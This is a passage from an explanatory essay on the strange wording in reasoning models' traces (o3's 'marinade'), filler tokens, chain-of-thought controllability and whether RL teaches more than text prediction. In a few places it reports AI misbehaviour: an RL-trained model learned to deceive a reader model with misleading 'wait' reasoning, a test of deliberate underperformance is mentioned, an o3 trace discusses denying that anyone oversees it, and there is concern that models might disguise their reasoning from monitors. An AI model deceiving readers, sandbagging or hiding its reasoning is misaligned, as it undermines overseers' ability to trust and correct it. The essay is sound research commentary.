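The rerun removes most of the evidence that R1 writes gibberish because of its training. It doesn't affect the two experiments on QwQ, which Jose still thinks are interesting. He believes, without much confidence, that the Qwen results depend less on the hosting company. The near-zero correlation is more useful than the cutting experiment, which would be hard to interpret even on a server with no faults. R1-Zero's score of 4.59 is also doubtful, because it is barely higher than R1's original 4.30 even though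 DeepSeek had taken steps to make R1 more readable. A hosting fault that affected both models would explain the similar scores.

### Shuffling, deleting and banning words

He and colleagues also tried gentler edits than cutting. They edited finished traces from four open models on mathematics problems, then made the models answer at once. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, but shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing the trace did, even though the correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the token-shuffled traces.

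To give its answer, the model therefore mainly needs an intact sentence that states it. The order of the sentences hardly matters by that point, though it may well have mattered while the model was writing them. The same pattern held in Qwen3 models after RL, even when the reward was random. The result shows what reading a trace as text looks like in an experiment, but these traces were mostly ordinary prose, so it doesn't show how a model reads "marinade".

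Deleting words from a finished trace can itself lower accuracy, because the model has never seen traces with gaps in them. In one test from *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026), a model wrote reasoning for two problems in a row. Removing all of its reasoning on the first problem lowered its accuracy on the second from 96.5% to 94.4%. Putting a single random token in the gap restored the accuracy, so the gap had to be filled, but the content was irrelevant. A small loss after deletion is therefore poor evidence that the deleted words were useful.

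Researchers can avoid such holes by banning words while the model is writing, so that it can continue another way. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) made "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and similar words less likely. Accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems hardly changed, and the traces became about 1,000 tokens shorter. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) seems to contradict this. It measured how much the network's internal state at each token reveals about the correct answer, and banned the words where it revealed the most. Most of these were also words that prompt further thinking. Accuracy fell significantly, while banning other words had little effect.

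The two experiments may disagree because they chose their words differently, but they suggest that how often a word appears or how empty it seems doesn't reliably indicate how useful it is. Banning "marinade" while o3 reasons would be more informative than deleting it afterwards.

1a3orn also predicts that if strange words refresh the context, they should come in long runs, because a single odd word wouldn't push stale reasoning very far back. But *Think Clearly* (2025) found that redundant tokens in ordinary traces also tend to come in continuous chunks, and that the model attends little to these chunks when it finishes reasoning. Long runs of "illusions" would therefore be unsurprising even if they refreshed nothing.

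### Can meaningless tokens do useful work?

METR's published excerpts from GPT-5's traces contain many rows of dots. A commenter on 1a3orn's post noticed that nearly every row had exactly sixteen, so the model can't have been using the dots to count anything, unless the count was in the parts that METR cut. The dots might still have helped, because the network computes something at every token, including a dot, and it can use the result at later tokens.

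Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that this can work. They mainly tested models on deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, since 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. The sums of different pairs don't depend on each other, so a network can work on a different pair at each dot and then check whether a third number completes any of them.

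A small model with 34 million parameters solved every twelve-number problem when it had dots to work with. Without them it got 66% right, which is close to chance. It learned to use the dots only if half of its training examples had the pair sums written out. The dots didn't help when it trained on dots alone, or when it trained on worked solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they usually do in human reasoning.

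Many commercial models now benefit from such filler, though none did in 2024. Baherwani and colleagues made 13 recent models answer without reasoning, sometimes after a fixed sequence such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The sequence was the same for every problem, so it contained no information about any of them. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on arithmetic, but its interface didn't let the researchers insert the filler themselves, which may have distorted the comparison. Other models gained nothing.

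The content and order of the filler also seem to matter. Counting worked best for Opus 4.5 but did nothing for Qwen3-235B, which did better with animal names on a different task. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) found that scrambled filler helps less than filler in its normal order, and that the benefit fades when the filler gets very long. In one of Baherwani's tests, filler improved multiplication even when the researchers prevented it from drawing on the question, so the network can't have been multiplying at those tokens. The filler may instead have changed where the model directed its attention when it answered.

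He et al. prove that on some problems no amount of fixed filler can replace a written trace. One example is tracking an object's position through a long series of rotations. The order of the rotations matters, so each one has to start from the result of the previous one. A single run of the network can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence, and filler lets it do more work in parallel but doesn't add sequential steps. Small models that wrote down each intermediate position solved every such problem, with up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced those notes with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from guessing among the 60 possible positions. Models trained further by RL on the answer alone also fell to chance.

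This limits what o3's loops could be doing. Strange words could store an intermediate result only if they vary with the problem, so a run of "illusions" that would be the same for every problem works at best like a row of dots. In a comment on *The unintelligibility is ours*, Schoen quotes nostalgebraist on a trace that repeated a 14-word phrase 14 times before the loop ended. nostalgebraist thinks that if this was computation at all, it was very inefficient.

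### Habits without benefits, and benefits without meaning

RL can make a model strongly favour certain meaningless words. Baherwani and colleagues showed Qwen3-235B worked examples with many kinds of filler, let it write its own filler, and rewarded it for correct answers. On multiplication, it settled within about 30 training steps on colours, fruits and the NATO alphabet. It also invented new filler, such as lists of cities and exotic animals. Yet writing filler raised the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct by only about one percentage point.

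That looks very much like a spandrel. Training directly scored only the answers that came after the filler tokens. Someone who saw the finished model list fruits before every multiplication might easily assume that the fruits helped it reach the answer.

Tokens with no ordinary meaning did help in other experiments. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to reason in a special set of such tokens. The model scored 90.6%, slightly below the 92.6% of a version that reasoned in words. Shuffling the tokens reduced the score to 82.8%, so the model was using information in their order. After RL, a few tokens were very common and the rest progressively rarer, much like words in human languages. 1a3orn expected this pattern, known as Zipf's law, if models really were thinking in strange tokens. The experiment shows that RL can refine a useful private language when developers set out to build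 one, but not that one develops by accident.

A model can also learn to use a familiar word in its own way. In another of Baherwani's experiments, the model earned a higher reward if it answered correctly and a base model that read its trace did not. It learned to state the right answer early, write "wait" or "however", argue its way to a wrong conclusion, and then give its first answer as the final one. It used "wait" to mark the answer it would keep, where a reader would expect a correction. This reward directly encouraged deception, unlike a reward for correct answers alone.

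### What usefulness shows

If OpenAI banned "marinade" from o3's traces and accuracy stayed the same, the result would fit both accounts. The word would be a by-product of training on the policy account and a mannerism of the genre, like "um" in speech, on the continuation account. The result would count only against the strict claim that training conditioned the base model on success, since conditioning would leave a useless word about as common as it was before training.

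If accuracy fell, the next step would be to replace the word with a synonym. A commenter on 1a3orn's post chants "math math math" to get into the right frame of mind, and suggests that models may do something similar. The chant contains no argument but works because of what "math" means, so "algebra algebra algebra" should work nearly as well. In a text predictor, words that suggest a mathematician at work should make good mathematics more likely to follow. If the synonym worked nearly as well as the original word, that would fit the continuation account.

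If "marinade" helped the model reach its answer but words with similar meanings did not, the token's ordinary meaning wouldn't explain how it helped. That would count against reading the trace as text, and anyone who searched the trace for the model's intentions could be badly misled.

Even if the strange tokens helped the model reach its answer, that would not show that it had stopped predicting text. Pfau and colleagues trained their small model purely on next-token prediction, using documents that contained rows of dots. Each dot the model used was a correct prediction of the next token in such a document, and the model also used it to do arithmetic that the document didn't show.

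## Can a model recognise, explain or change its own strange wording?

Someone who can write legalese can usually spot it in a document, say roughly what "hereinafter" means, and stop writing that way on request. If o3's odd wording is a genre that a text predictor has learned, o3 should likewise treat "marinade" and "vantage" in a prompt as signs of a particular kind of text, give them stable meanings, and write its trace in plain English when told to. If the policy account is right, o3 need not have any of these abilities. RL rewarded outputs in which o3 wrote these words in its own trace, and the words might have no effect on o3 anywhere else.

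Neither prediction is strict. People can speak a dialect without being able to define its words, and a network could learn to write in a genre without learning any facts about it. But a policy that stores a result in an odd word must be able to recover the result from that word later, so the word can't be entirely opaque to it.

The tests of o3 are also mostly informal. The model's weights are not public, and users normally see only a summary of the trace. According to Schoen, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B doesn't use o3's vocabulary, so outsiders can't study the vocabulary there either.

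### Asking for an explanation

nostalgebraist asked o3 to think about the words "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim" until it had figured them out. The model treated them as a puzzle. It converted the length of each word into a letter, which gave "HFIJGHFH". It replaced the words with synonyms, such as "soak" for "marinade" and "mirages" for "illusions", and tried to make a word from the initials. It also tried shifting letters along the alphabet.

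The model then considered that there might be no hidden meaning and that "the trick is to disclaim illusions". Next it produced the 14-fold repetition that nostalgebraist considered so inefficient as computation, wrote "(lol)", and went back to ciphers. Several similar loops followed. The model never remarked that it kept writing the phrase it couldn't interpret.

The loop fails completely as an explanation, but it is less clearly a failure of text prediction. "Disclaim" fits the English sentence it appears in, and the words after it often accompany it in o3's traces. After many such words, a text predictor should assign a high probability to more of them. The model could therefore be recognising the genre by continuing it, even though it can't comment on it. But base models also get stuck repeating ordinary phrases, so the loop may show only a tendency to copy.

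After a loop, o3 sometimes writes something that sounds embarrassed, as if it had noticed the repetition. nostalgebraist has seen one such remark, "Ok I'm going insane", word for word in other traces, so it may be as much a set phrase as "vantage illusions".

GPT-5 at first seemed to do better. In a coding task that METR published, its trace includes the phrase "we also must ensure marinade" and then names the model that the code has to call. METR found many uses of the word but couldn't determine what it meant. A user then told GPT-5 that the word came from its own traces and asked about it. GPT-5 answered that "marinade" was its shorthand for a hard requirement, something to be "baked into" the solution.

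That definition is sensible, but anyone could infer it from the excerpt, where the word comes between "must ensure" and the thing to be ensured. Another user asked a similar question several times and got "must keep", "let this soak in" and various unrelated suggestions. The definition therefore looks like a guess based on context and on what a marinade does to meat.

A commenter suggested that a fairer test would be to give the model the excerpt up to "marinade, meaning" and let it continue. The network would then have to predict text that explains the word, whereas the original question required the assistant to remember something. If repeated continuations gave consistent definitions that also fitted passages the model hadn't been shown, the word would have a stable meaning that the network could put into English.

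Some of o3's other odd usages are fairly easy to translate. In a trace from before its safety training, it writes that ChatGPT is designed to "disclaim illusions of oversight", which in context means denying that anyone is overseeing it. Elsewhere a developer's instruction "overshadows" a user's, where most people would write "overrides". A model of text could plausibly produce these stretched uses of ordinary words, but "marinade" is harder to explain this way.

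### Putting the odd words in a prompt

The pseudonymous writer faul_sname asked o3 to invent a sudoku with unusual rules and put some of o3's own odd words in the request, including "marinade disclaim illusions". The visible reasoning didn't mention them. When faul_sname used "glitch quantum glitch syntax" instead, o3 remarked on the phrase and decided it was probably a stylistic choice. Another user informally found that GPT-5 ignored the same words as o3.

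faul_sname's tentative explanation was that the odd words work as padding, which nudges the network's internal state in some simple direction without having a meaning. A count in o3's published traces then raised doubts. In one test of deliberate underperformance, "marinade" occurred 114 times, and 100 of those were in the same phrase, "they parted disclaim marinade". Pure padding would have no reason to keep such fixed company. The phrase is more like "kith and kin", where hardly anyone could define "kith" and nobody needs to.

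The prompt test may be unreliable. When another commenter reran the "glitch" prompt, o3 mentioned only wanting "a more glitchy feel". When the commenter then tried near-synonyms of the odd words, such as "renounce sauce renounce visions", o3 briefly considered whether the user wanted no references. A glitch-themed sudoku is also easier to imagine than a disclaim-themed one, so the choice of comparison words could explain the difference. The summaries could also explain it, since they may have left out a remark that was in the full trace.

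Even a reliable version would be hard to interpret. If o3 didn't comment on the words, that could mean they have no effect outside the trace, as the policy account allows, or that they are too familiar to o3 to prompt a comment. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter would have to check whether the words in the prompt changed anything else, such as how often similar words appeared in the trace that followed.

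### Separate channels

Schoen objects that such tests are weak evidence of whether o3 can use the words in its reasoning, because the user's message is a separate channel from the trace. He was still surprised that the models seem so completely unable to recognise their own wording.

There is also a practical obstacle to asking o3 about its wording, because it doesn't keep its traces from one message to the next. If a user asks what it meant by a word in an earlier trace, o3 has to answer without seeing that trace.

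Channel separation explains the sudoku test well, since the odd words were in the user's message and o3 had presumably seen few users write like that. It explains the cipher test less well. As nostalgebraist points out, o3 was analysing the string and repeating it side by side in the same trace. Both were therefore in the same channel, and o3 still didn't connect them.

The continuation account is compatible with separate channels, but only if the genre is defined more narrowly, as "what comes after the analysis marker" rather than "how o3 reasons". A good predictor of how o3 reasons should recognise that reasoning when someone quotes it, just as a base model that can write a sonnet can also continue an essay that quotes one. If o3 can produce its idiom only after the marker, its skill is narrower than the base model's skill with sonnets, and closer to what the policy account describes.

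### Who is "Myself"?

In its traces, o3 also often writes "Myself", with a capital letter, where English would have "I". This may bear on who is supposed to be writing the trace. Schoen's impression is that the word fairly consistently refers to the writer of the trace as distinct from ChatGPT, the assistant that the user talks to.

One excerpt OpenAI published contains both "Myself (analysis channel)", which is internal, and "Myself as ChatGPT", which might break the rule against using code. In another released trace, the model discusses ChatGPT almost as a third party. It writes that it has seen ChatGPT's responses to similar prompts and can approximate its reasoning, then works out what ChatGPT would say if asked whether it was being overseen.

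nostalgebraist had the same idea on first seeing the word but became less sure. Most uses seem interchangeable with "I" or "we", and o3 also writes "Myself (the assistant)", which undermines the distinction. Schoen acknowledges a further complication: every system prompt begins by telling the model that it is ChatGPT, so the name would turn up anyway. He says the clearest cases are in a prisoner's dilemma game, but he could release only a few traces.

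In the published excerpts, o3 sometimes distinguishes the two roles, but the excerpts don't show that it reserves "Myself" for one of them. If it did, the trace would fit the continuation account naturally, as a narrator writing about what the ChatGPT character should say. But a policy could also use a label to keep two sets of rules apart, as a programmer gives two variables different names.

nostalgebraist also noticed that the trace never seems to take "you" as addressed to its own writer. Instructions are always for the assistant. That would matter a great deal for anyone who tried to tell a model how to write its trace.

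### Telling a model how to write its trace

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tests whether models can follow rules about how they write their traces. The researchers took problems from five existing benchmarks covering science questions, general knowledge, calls to software tools and bug fixing. They paired each problem with one rule, such as writing only in lowercase, avoiding certain words related to the problem, or adding a given word to every sentence. They ran the resulting set of more than 13,000 tasks on 13 reasoning models and measured the share of traces that followed the rule.

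Scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models had often understood the instruction, because they noted in their traces that they were breaking the rule and then kept breaking it. So they can't all have thought the rule applied to the answer rather than the trace. Telling them that someone was monitoring them improved the scores only slightly. An automated search for better prompts helped with the rules used in the search, but much less with new ones, such as leaving out the spaces between words.

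Larger models scored somewhat higher and, all else equal, models scored lower when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI also followed one open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, through its RL training on mathematics, during which its score fell more than tenfold.

Such a fall is hard to explain if RL merely conditions a model on success. As with single tokens, conditioning would make traces that follow the rule rarer only if they succeeded less often than traces in general, and a tenfold fall would require them to succeed only a tenth as often. Avoiding a useful word might lower the success rate somewhat, but writing in lowercase should hardly affect it. It seems more likely that the model learned a way of writing on training problems without such rules, then kept to it when a rule appeared.

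Longer traces could also explain the drop in score. If a single slip fails a trace, a long trace can fail even when the model follows the rule in nearly every sentence. Suppose each sentence has a 98% chance of following the rule. A trace of *n* sentences then passes with probability 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 67% for 20 sentences and 5% for 150. If RL lengthened the traces that much, the score would fall more than tenfold even if the model controlled each sentence as well as before. Scoring each sentence separately would show whether this is the cause.

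The problem may also extend beyond traces. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2026) reports that models trained to reason at length, whether by RL or by imitating long traces, often become worse at following users' instructions in general, especially when their outputs are long. Simple fixes partly restored instruction-following but made the reasoning worse. Since imitating traces is ordinary next-token training, weak control can arise without optimizing for reward.

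These results are evidence against a simple form of the continuation account, in which the prompt still determines the genre. A base model's style depends heavily on the preceding text, so a description of the reasoning to come should affect that reasoning. The results are consistent with a predictor whose style is so fixed that the prompt hardly changes it. But the more rigid the style, the less the model resembles janus's simulator, whose main appeal was that it could continue a text in any voice. The policy account predicts this rigidity, because a reward for correct answers doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is in lowercase.

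OpenAI says it doesn't yet understand why control is so weak. It is concerned that models might disguise their reasoning, so the rules it describes restrict style and vocabulary rather than require models to put drifted words into plain English. A model that couldn't keep to lowercase might still be able to write "requirement" instead of "marinade".

### Giving the trace to another model

If a drifted trace is a set of private notes, a different model should get little from it. Three studies have passed traces between models, but the traces were mostly readable, so the results show how well models can use each other's traces without drift.

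In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested five open models on questions that require calculating a medical value from a patient's notes. They removed any explicit statement of the answer from a reasoning trace and gave the models the rest in place of their own reasoning. The models then agreed on an answer up to 66% of the time, against a baseline of 25%, though some of that agreement was on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B got 24% of questions right with a trace from a weak model, compared with 43% with its own.

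They also trained two small models with GRPO and checked how other models used the traces before and after:

| Model that wrote the trace | Readers' agreement before RL | After RL | Readers' accuracy before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 11% | 39% | 30% | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25% | 46% | 25% | 44% |

Readers agreed more after RL, although in the first case they were not right more often. If RL had turned the traces into private notes, they should have agreed less. These were small models with brief training, and nobody claims that their wording drifted, so the result shows only that RL doesn't make traces private from the start.

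Handing over an unfinished trace is harder. In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a larger model begin solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems and a smaller one finish them. They chose where to cut each trace based on how much of its total log probability had accumulated.

| Begun by | Finished by | Finisher alone | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
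| Gemma 4B | Gemma 1B | 36.3% | 41.8% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 4B | Llama 8B | 47.8% | 43.6% | 53.2% | 63.8% |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 47.8% | 42.2% | 46.3% | 50.1% |
| Llama 70B | Gemma 1B | 36.3% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 42.0% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that models continue traces from their own family more reliably. Their results support this for Gemma but not for Llama. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model did worse when given the first quarter or half of a larger Llama model's solution than when given no help, even though that opening was in plain language.

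Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, found even lower success rates when models continued another model's reasoning. They chose problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts and started its trace with part of a correct one from a stronger model. On a set of mathematics problems shared by ten models, none solved more than 9.2%, even when the partial trace came from the model it had originally learned to imitate. So if a model couldn't use o3's trace on a hard problem, that could show that "marinade" was a private code only if the model did clearly better with a plainly worded trace of the same quality.

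A second experiment by Li and Goyal bears more directly on the two accounts. They interrupted a model's trace with a passage the same model had written for a different problem. A model that simply continued the text in front of it would finish the wrong problem. One 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had learned to reason by imitating R1, returned to the original problem and solved it 60.6% of the time. Two versions with further RL did so 82.4% and 88.0% of the time.

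RL had apparently made the output depend less on the most recent text and more on the original question. The policy account predicts this, though a predictor conditioned on a correct answer would also have to return to the question. RL doesn't guarantee recovery, however. AM-Thinking-32B, whose training included RL and which had the best mathematics scores of the 15 models tested, recovered only 33.4% of the time.

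## Does RL teach anything that text prediction could not?

RL seemed to help Li and Goyal's small models return to the original question after an interruption. The starting model could already do this more than half the time, so RL may only have made an existing skill more reliable. Researchers distinguish a new skill from a rare one by giving the base model many attempts at a problem and checking whether any trace succeeds.

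### Many attempts at one problem

The usual measure is pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, it fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one 10% of the time and the harder one 1% of the time. After RL, the model solves the easier one 90% of the time and the harder one once in ten thousand attempts. Averaged over the two problems, the scores are:

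| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.5% | 48.2% | 96.2% |
| After RL | 45.0% | 50.1% | 51.3% |

On a single attempt, the RL model's success rate is eight times the base model's. With 256 attempts, the base model solves nearly every problem, while the RL model still solves only about half because it now almost never writes the text that solved the harder problem.

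Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, code and problems with pictures. In one run they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
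|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 American competition, the same base model solved 23 at least once. A version that other developers had trained with RL solved 19 of those 23 and no others. But on an easier set of mathematics problems, models trained with each of the six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared stayed ahead of the base model even at 256 attempts, though by little more than a percentage point at most.

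Some of the base model's rare successes could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read its traces for the hardest problems it solved. They found at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems in school arithmetic and for 5 of 6 competition problems, excluding one unclear case.

One trace, printed in full, shows how hard this is to judge. The problem is to find how many of 900 residents own all four of a diamond ring, golf clubs, a garden spade and a bag of candy hearts. The base model gets a negative number, writes that this is impossible, tries again, and gets 73, which is correct. On the way it adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The method is right, and the model corrected itself without any RL, but it was also lucky that the two arithmetic errors canceled.

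Some of the improvement on the first attempt may have little to do with reasoning. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a newer base model, base models often make formatting errors, and their scores depend heavily on the worked examples in the prompt. RL removes these errors quickly because a badly formatted answer gets no reward.

### Why lost solutions count against conditioning

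The fall in pass@256 is evidence against the strict version of the continuation account, although these results are often taken to support the similar claim that RL only brings out what the base model already had. A base model conditioned on success would solve every problem it had ever solved on the first attempt. Even the optimum under a KL penalty has a higher success rate than the base model on every problem the base model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so its pass@*k* should never fall below the base model's for any *k*.

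In practice, training on some problems changes the weights the network uses for others, and solutions disappear. A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent this. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, single-attempt accuracy was about the same as without it, but pass@128 was much lower.

Their best evidence that the traces are still the base model's kind of text comes from perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a given text. For a text of *T* tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*T*</sub> it is

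PPL = exp( −(1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ln *P*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | everything before it) )

Researchers took two competition problems, sampled 16 responses to each from a base model and from its RL version, and measured each response's perplexity under the base model. The RL version's responses had about the same perplexity as the base model's most predictable responses, so the base model would readily have written them.

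A sample of two problems is small, and perplexity is also poor at detecting odd words. Suppose a trace has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.3 nats, for a perplexity of 1.35. If the base model gave one "marinade" a probability of one in ten million, it would add 16 nats to the total loss but raise the perplexity only to 1.37. So the result rules out a trace full of gibberish but not an occasional strange word.

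### Better traces without training

If the skill is already in the base model's probabilities, it should be possible to get it out without RL. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, did this by changing only how they drew text from the model. They aimed for what they call the power distribution,

*p*<sub>*α*</sub>(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*)<sup>*α*</sup>

where *p*(*y*) is the base model's probability for a complete output and *α* is 4 in their main experiments. Outputs that were already likely become much more likely, and the rest become rare.

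This is different from sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Consider a simplified case, adapted from theirs, in which a solution can open in two ways. Opening A has only one continuation, and the whole text has a probability of 0.44. Opening B has two continuations, with probabilities of 0.28 each. Ordinary sampling chooses B 56% of the time. With *α* = 2, low-temperature sampling squares the probabilities of the openings, 0.44 and 0.56, and chooses B 62% of the time. The power distribution squares the probabilities of the complete texts:

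A: 0.44² = 0.194  B: 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157

It chooses A 55% of the time, so it favours an opening that leads to one very plausible solution over an opening that leads to several mediocre ones. This is useful in reasoning, where a tempting early step can ruin everything after it.

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because that would require adding up the probabilities of all possible outputs, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program has the model write 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and has the model rewrite everything from there. It keeps either the new version or the old one, depending on how probable each is under the base model. After ten such rewrites it moves on to the next 192 tokens, and it never checks whether the answer is correct.

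For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics, the scores were:

| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power distribution | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After GRPO on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On mathematics, low temperature alone closes two thirds of the gap between the base model and the RL model. Sampling from the power distribution closes most of the rest, but takes about nine times as many tokens. The programming result somewhat overstates how well the method compares with RL, because the RL model had trained only on mathematics. With a small Phi model, the same kind of RL lowered the programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so it was a weak baseline there.

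This is good evidence for the continuation account of skill, since text prediction combined with a preference for likely text does nearly as well as this amount of RL. But it is evidence against that account of drift, because sharpening makes strange traces much rarer. In the earlier example, the base model wrote correct answers in plain wording nine times as often as in odd wording. If each kind were a single output, raising its probability to the fourth power would turn 9 to 1 into 6,561 to 1. GRPO's outputs were concentrated where the base model's probabilities were highest, even more than the power distribution's were. In these experiments, then, RL moved traces towards the most typical text, so something else must have made "marinade" common in o3.

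### One format wins

Most base models have secret or poorly documented training data, so outsiders can't tell which documents a trace resembles. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by training models with 150 million and one billion parameters from scratch. They trained on mathematical documents and up to three collections of solved problems, each in a recognizable format. The solutions in TinyGSM are short programs, those in OpenMathInstruct1 are code in another style, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are ordinary prose. The researchers then used RL to reward correct answers to school arithmetic problems and counted how often each format appeared in the output.

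A single format usually took over within one pass through the training problems. In one run, the small model at first wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and RL made it switch to TinyGSM, which was more accurate. With twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the starting proportions were similar and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but RL settled on OpenMathInstruct1, and the model ended up less accurate than the first. The billion-parameter models tended to settle on prose.

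The continuation account predicts this in one respect, because RL selected a genre that the model had learned from actual documents rather than inventing one. However, conditioning on success would have kept every format that sometimes led to a correct answer, in proportion to how often it did so, so the less accurate format would not have replaced the more accurate one. In one run, using a KL coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001 preserved some of the prose answers and kept pass@64 stable, with little effect on first-attempt accuracy.

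RL also made outputs more uniform in details that don't affect the answer. One model had learned only from TinyGSM, whose programs begin with a note that restates the question. Python accepts single or double quotation marks around such a note, and the model used both at first but settled on one kind during RL. The same sort of feedback could entrench a preference for "marinade", though TinyGSM contained both kinds of quotation mark, while no known genre of worked solutions contains "marinade".

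### Problems the starting model never solved

The best-known claim that RL can go further comes from Nvidia's ProRL project, whose 2025 paper claimed that prolonged RL "expands reasoning boundaries". The researchers started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They trained it for much longer than usual, with a KL penalty whose reference model they periodically replaced.

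Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts per problem. Four of them had also worked on ProRL, so this is not an independent check, but they had no obvious motive to play down its gains. Two kinds of puzzle show how the comparison can depend on the number of attempts:

| Puzzle | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
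| Hard graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

ProRL kept its lead on three other kinds of puzzle at the largest number of attempts tested. Over about 3,400 questions, the later of two ProRL models solved 48 that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but lost 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Chance alone would produce some gains and losses, but not such a large imbalance. Wu and colleagues also found more losses than gains for each of the other RL models they tested, although both numbers were small for the 14-billion-parameter models.

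RL also made the ProRL model worse at predicting other models' reasoning on many of these questions. On competition problems that neither it nor its starting model solved, its perplexity on traces by Claude Sonnet 4 was 14.9, compared with 8.8 for the starting model. But on the questions it learned to solve during RL, its perplexity on such traces fell.

Solving a new problem after RL doesn't by itself refute the continuation account, because the base model may already have had a small chance of solving it. Conditioning on success would make even a one-in-a-million solution certain. If a model fails *k* times in a row, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3/*k*, because (1 − 3/*k*)<sup>*k*</sup> is roughly 0.05. After 8,192 failures, that bound is about one in 2,700, which is small but not zero, so "beyond the base model" always means beyond it at some number of attempts.

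In practice, RL can only reinforce successes that occur. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of sixteen samples contains a success 0.16% of the time, and the other groups give GRPO no training signal. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary RL stalls because this happens on the problems that most require new reasoning, and that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model further. If practice on easier problems raised the success rate on the hard one to 1%, 15% of groups would contain a success for RL to reinforce. The solution would then have become common because a skill transferred from the easier problems, which is a departure from conditioning.

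The two sides disagree more about what to expect from better training than about the measurements. Ordinary RL on mathematics and code mostly makes rare successes common. It also adds a few new successes, but loses more than it adds. Longer or better-organized training can sometimes do more, particularly on puzzles where the starting model was weak. Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration, or repeated interaction with an environment, might overcome this limit. All of these comparisons use open models, because outsiders can't draw thousands of samples from o3's base model. They therefore don't show how far RL took o3 beyond that base model.

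### Learning from another model's traces

A reverse experiment trains a fresh model to predict traces produced by an RL-trained model. If RL gave that model abilities that text prediction can't convey, the fresh model should perform worse.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller Qwen and Llama models on outputs from R1, using about 800,000 samples for the Qwen models. This was ordinary next-token training, with no reward. DeepSeek also tried large-scale RL directly on a 32-billion-parameter model. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the model fine-tuned on R1's outputs solved 72.6% of the problems on a single attempt, while the model trained by RL solved 47.0%, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

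So next-token training on RL-made traces taught more skill than RL did. The comparison is unequal because the imitator benefited from all the RL that had gone into a much larger teacher. But it does show that a text predictor can learn much of the skill from the traces once they exist.

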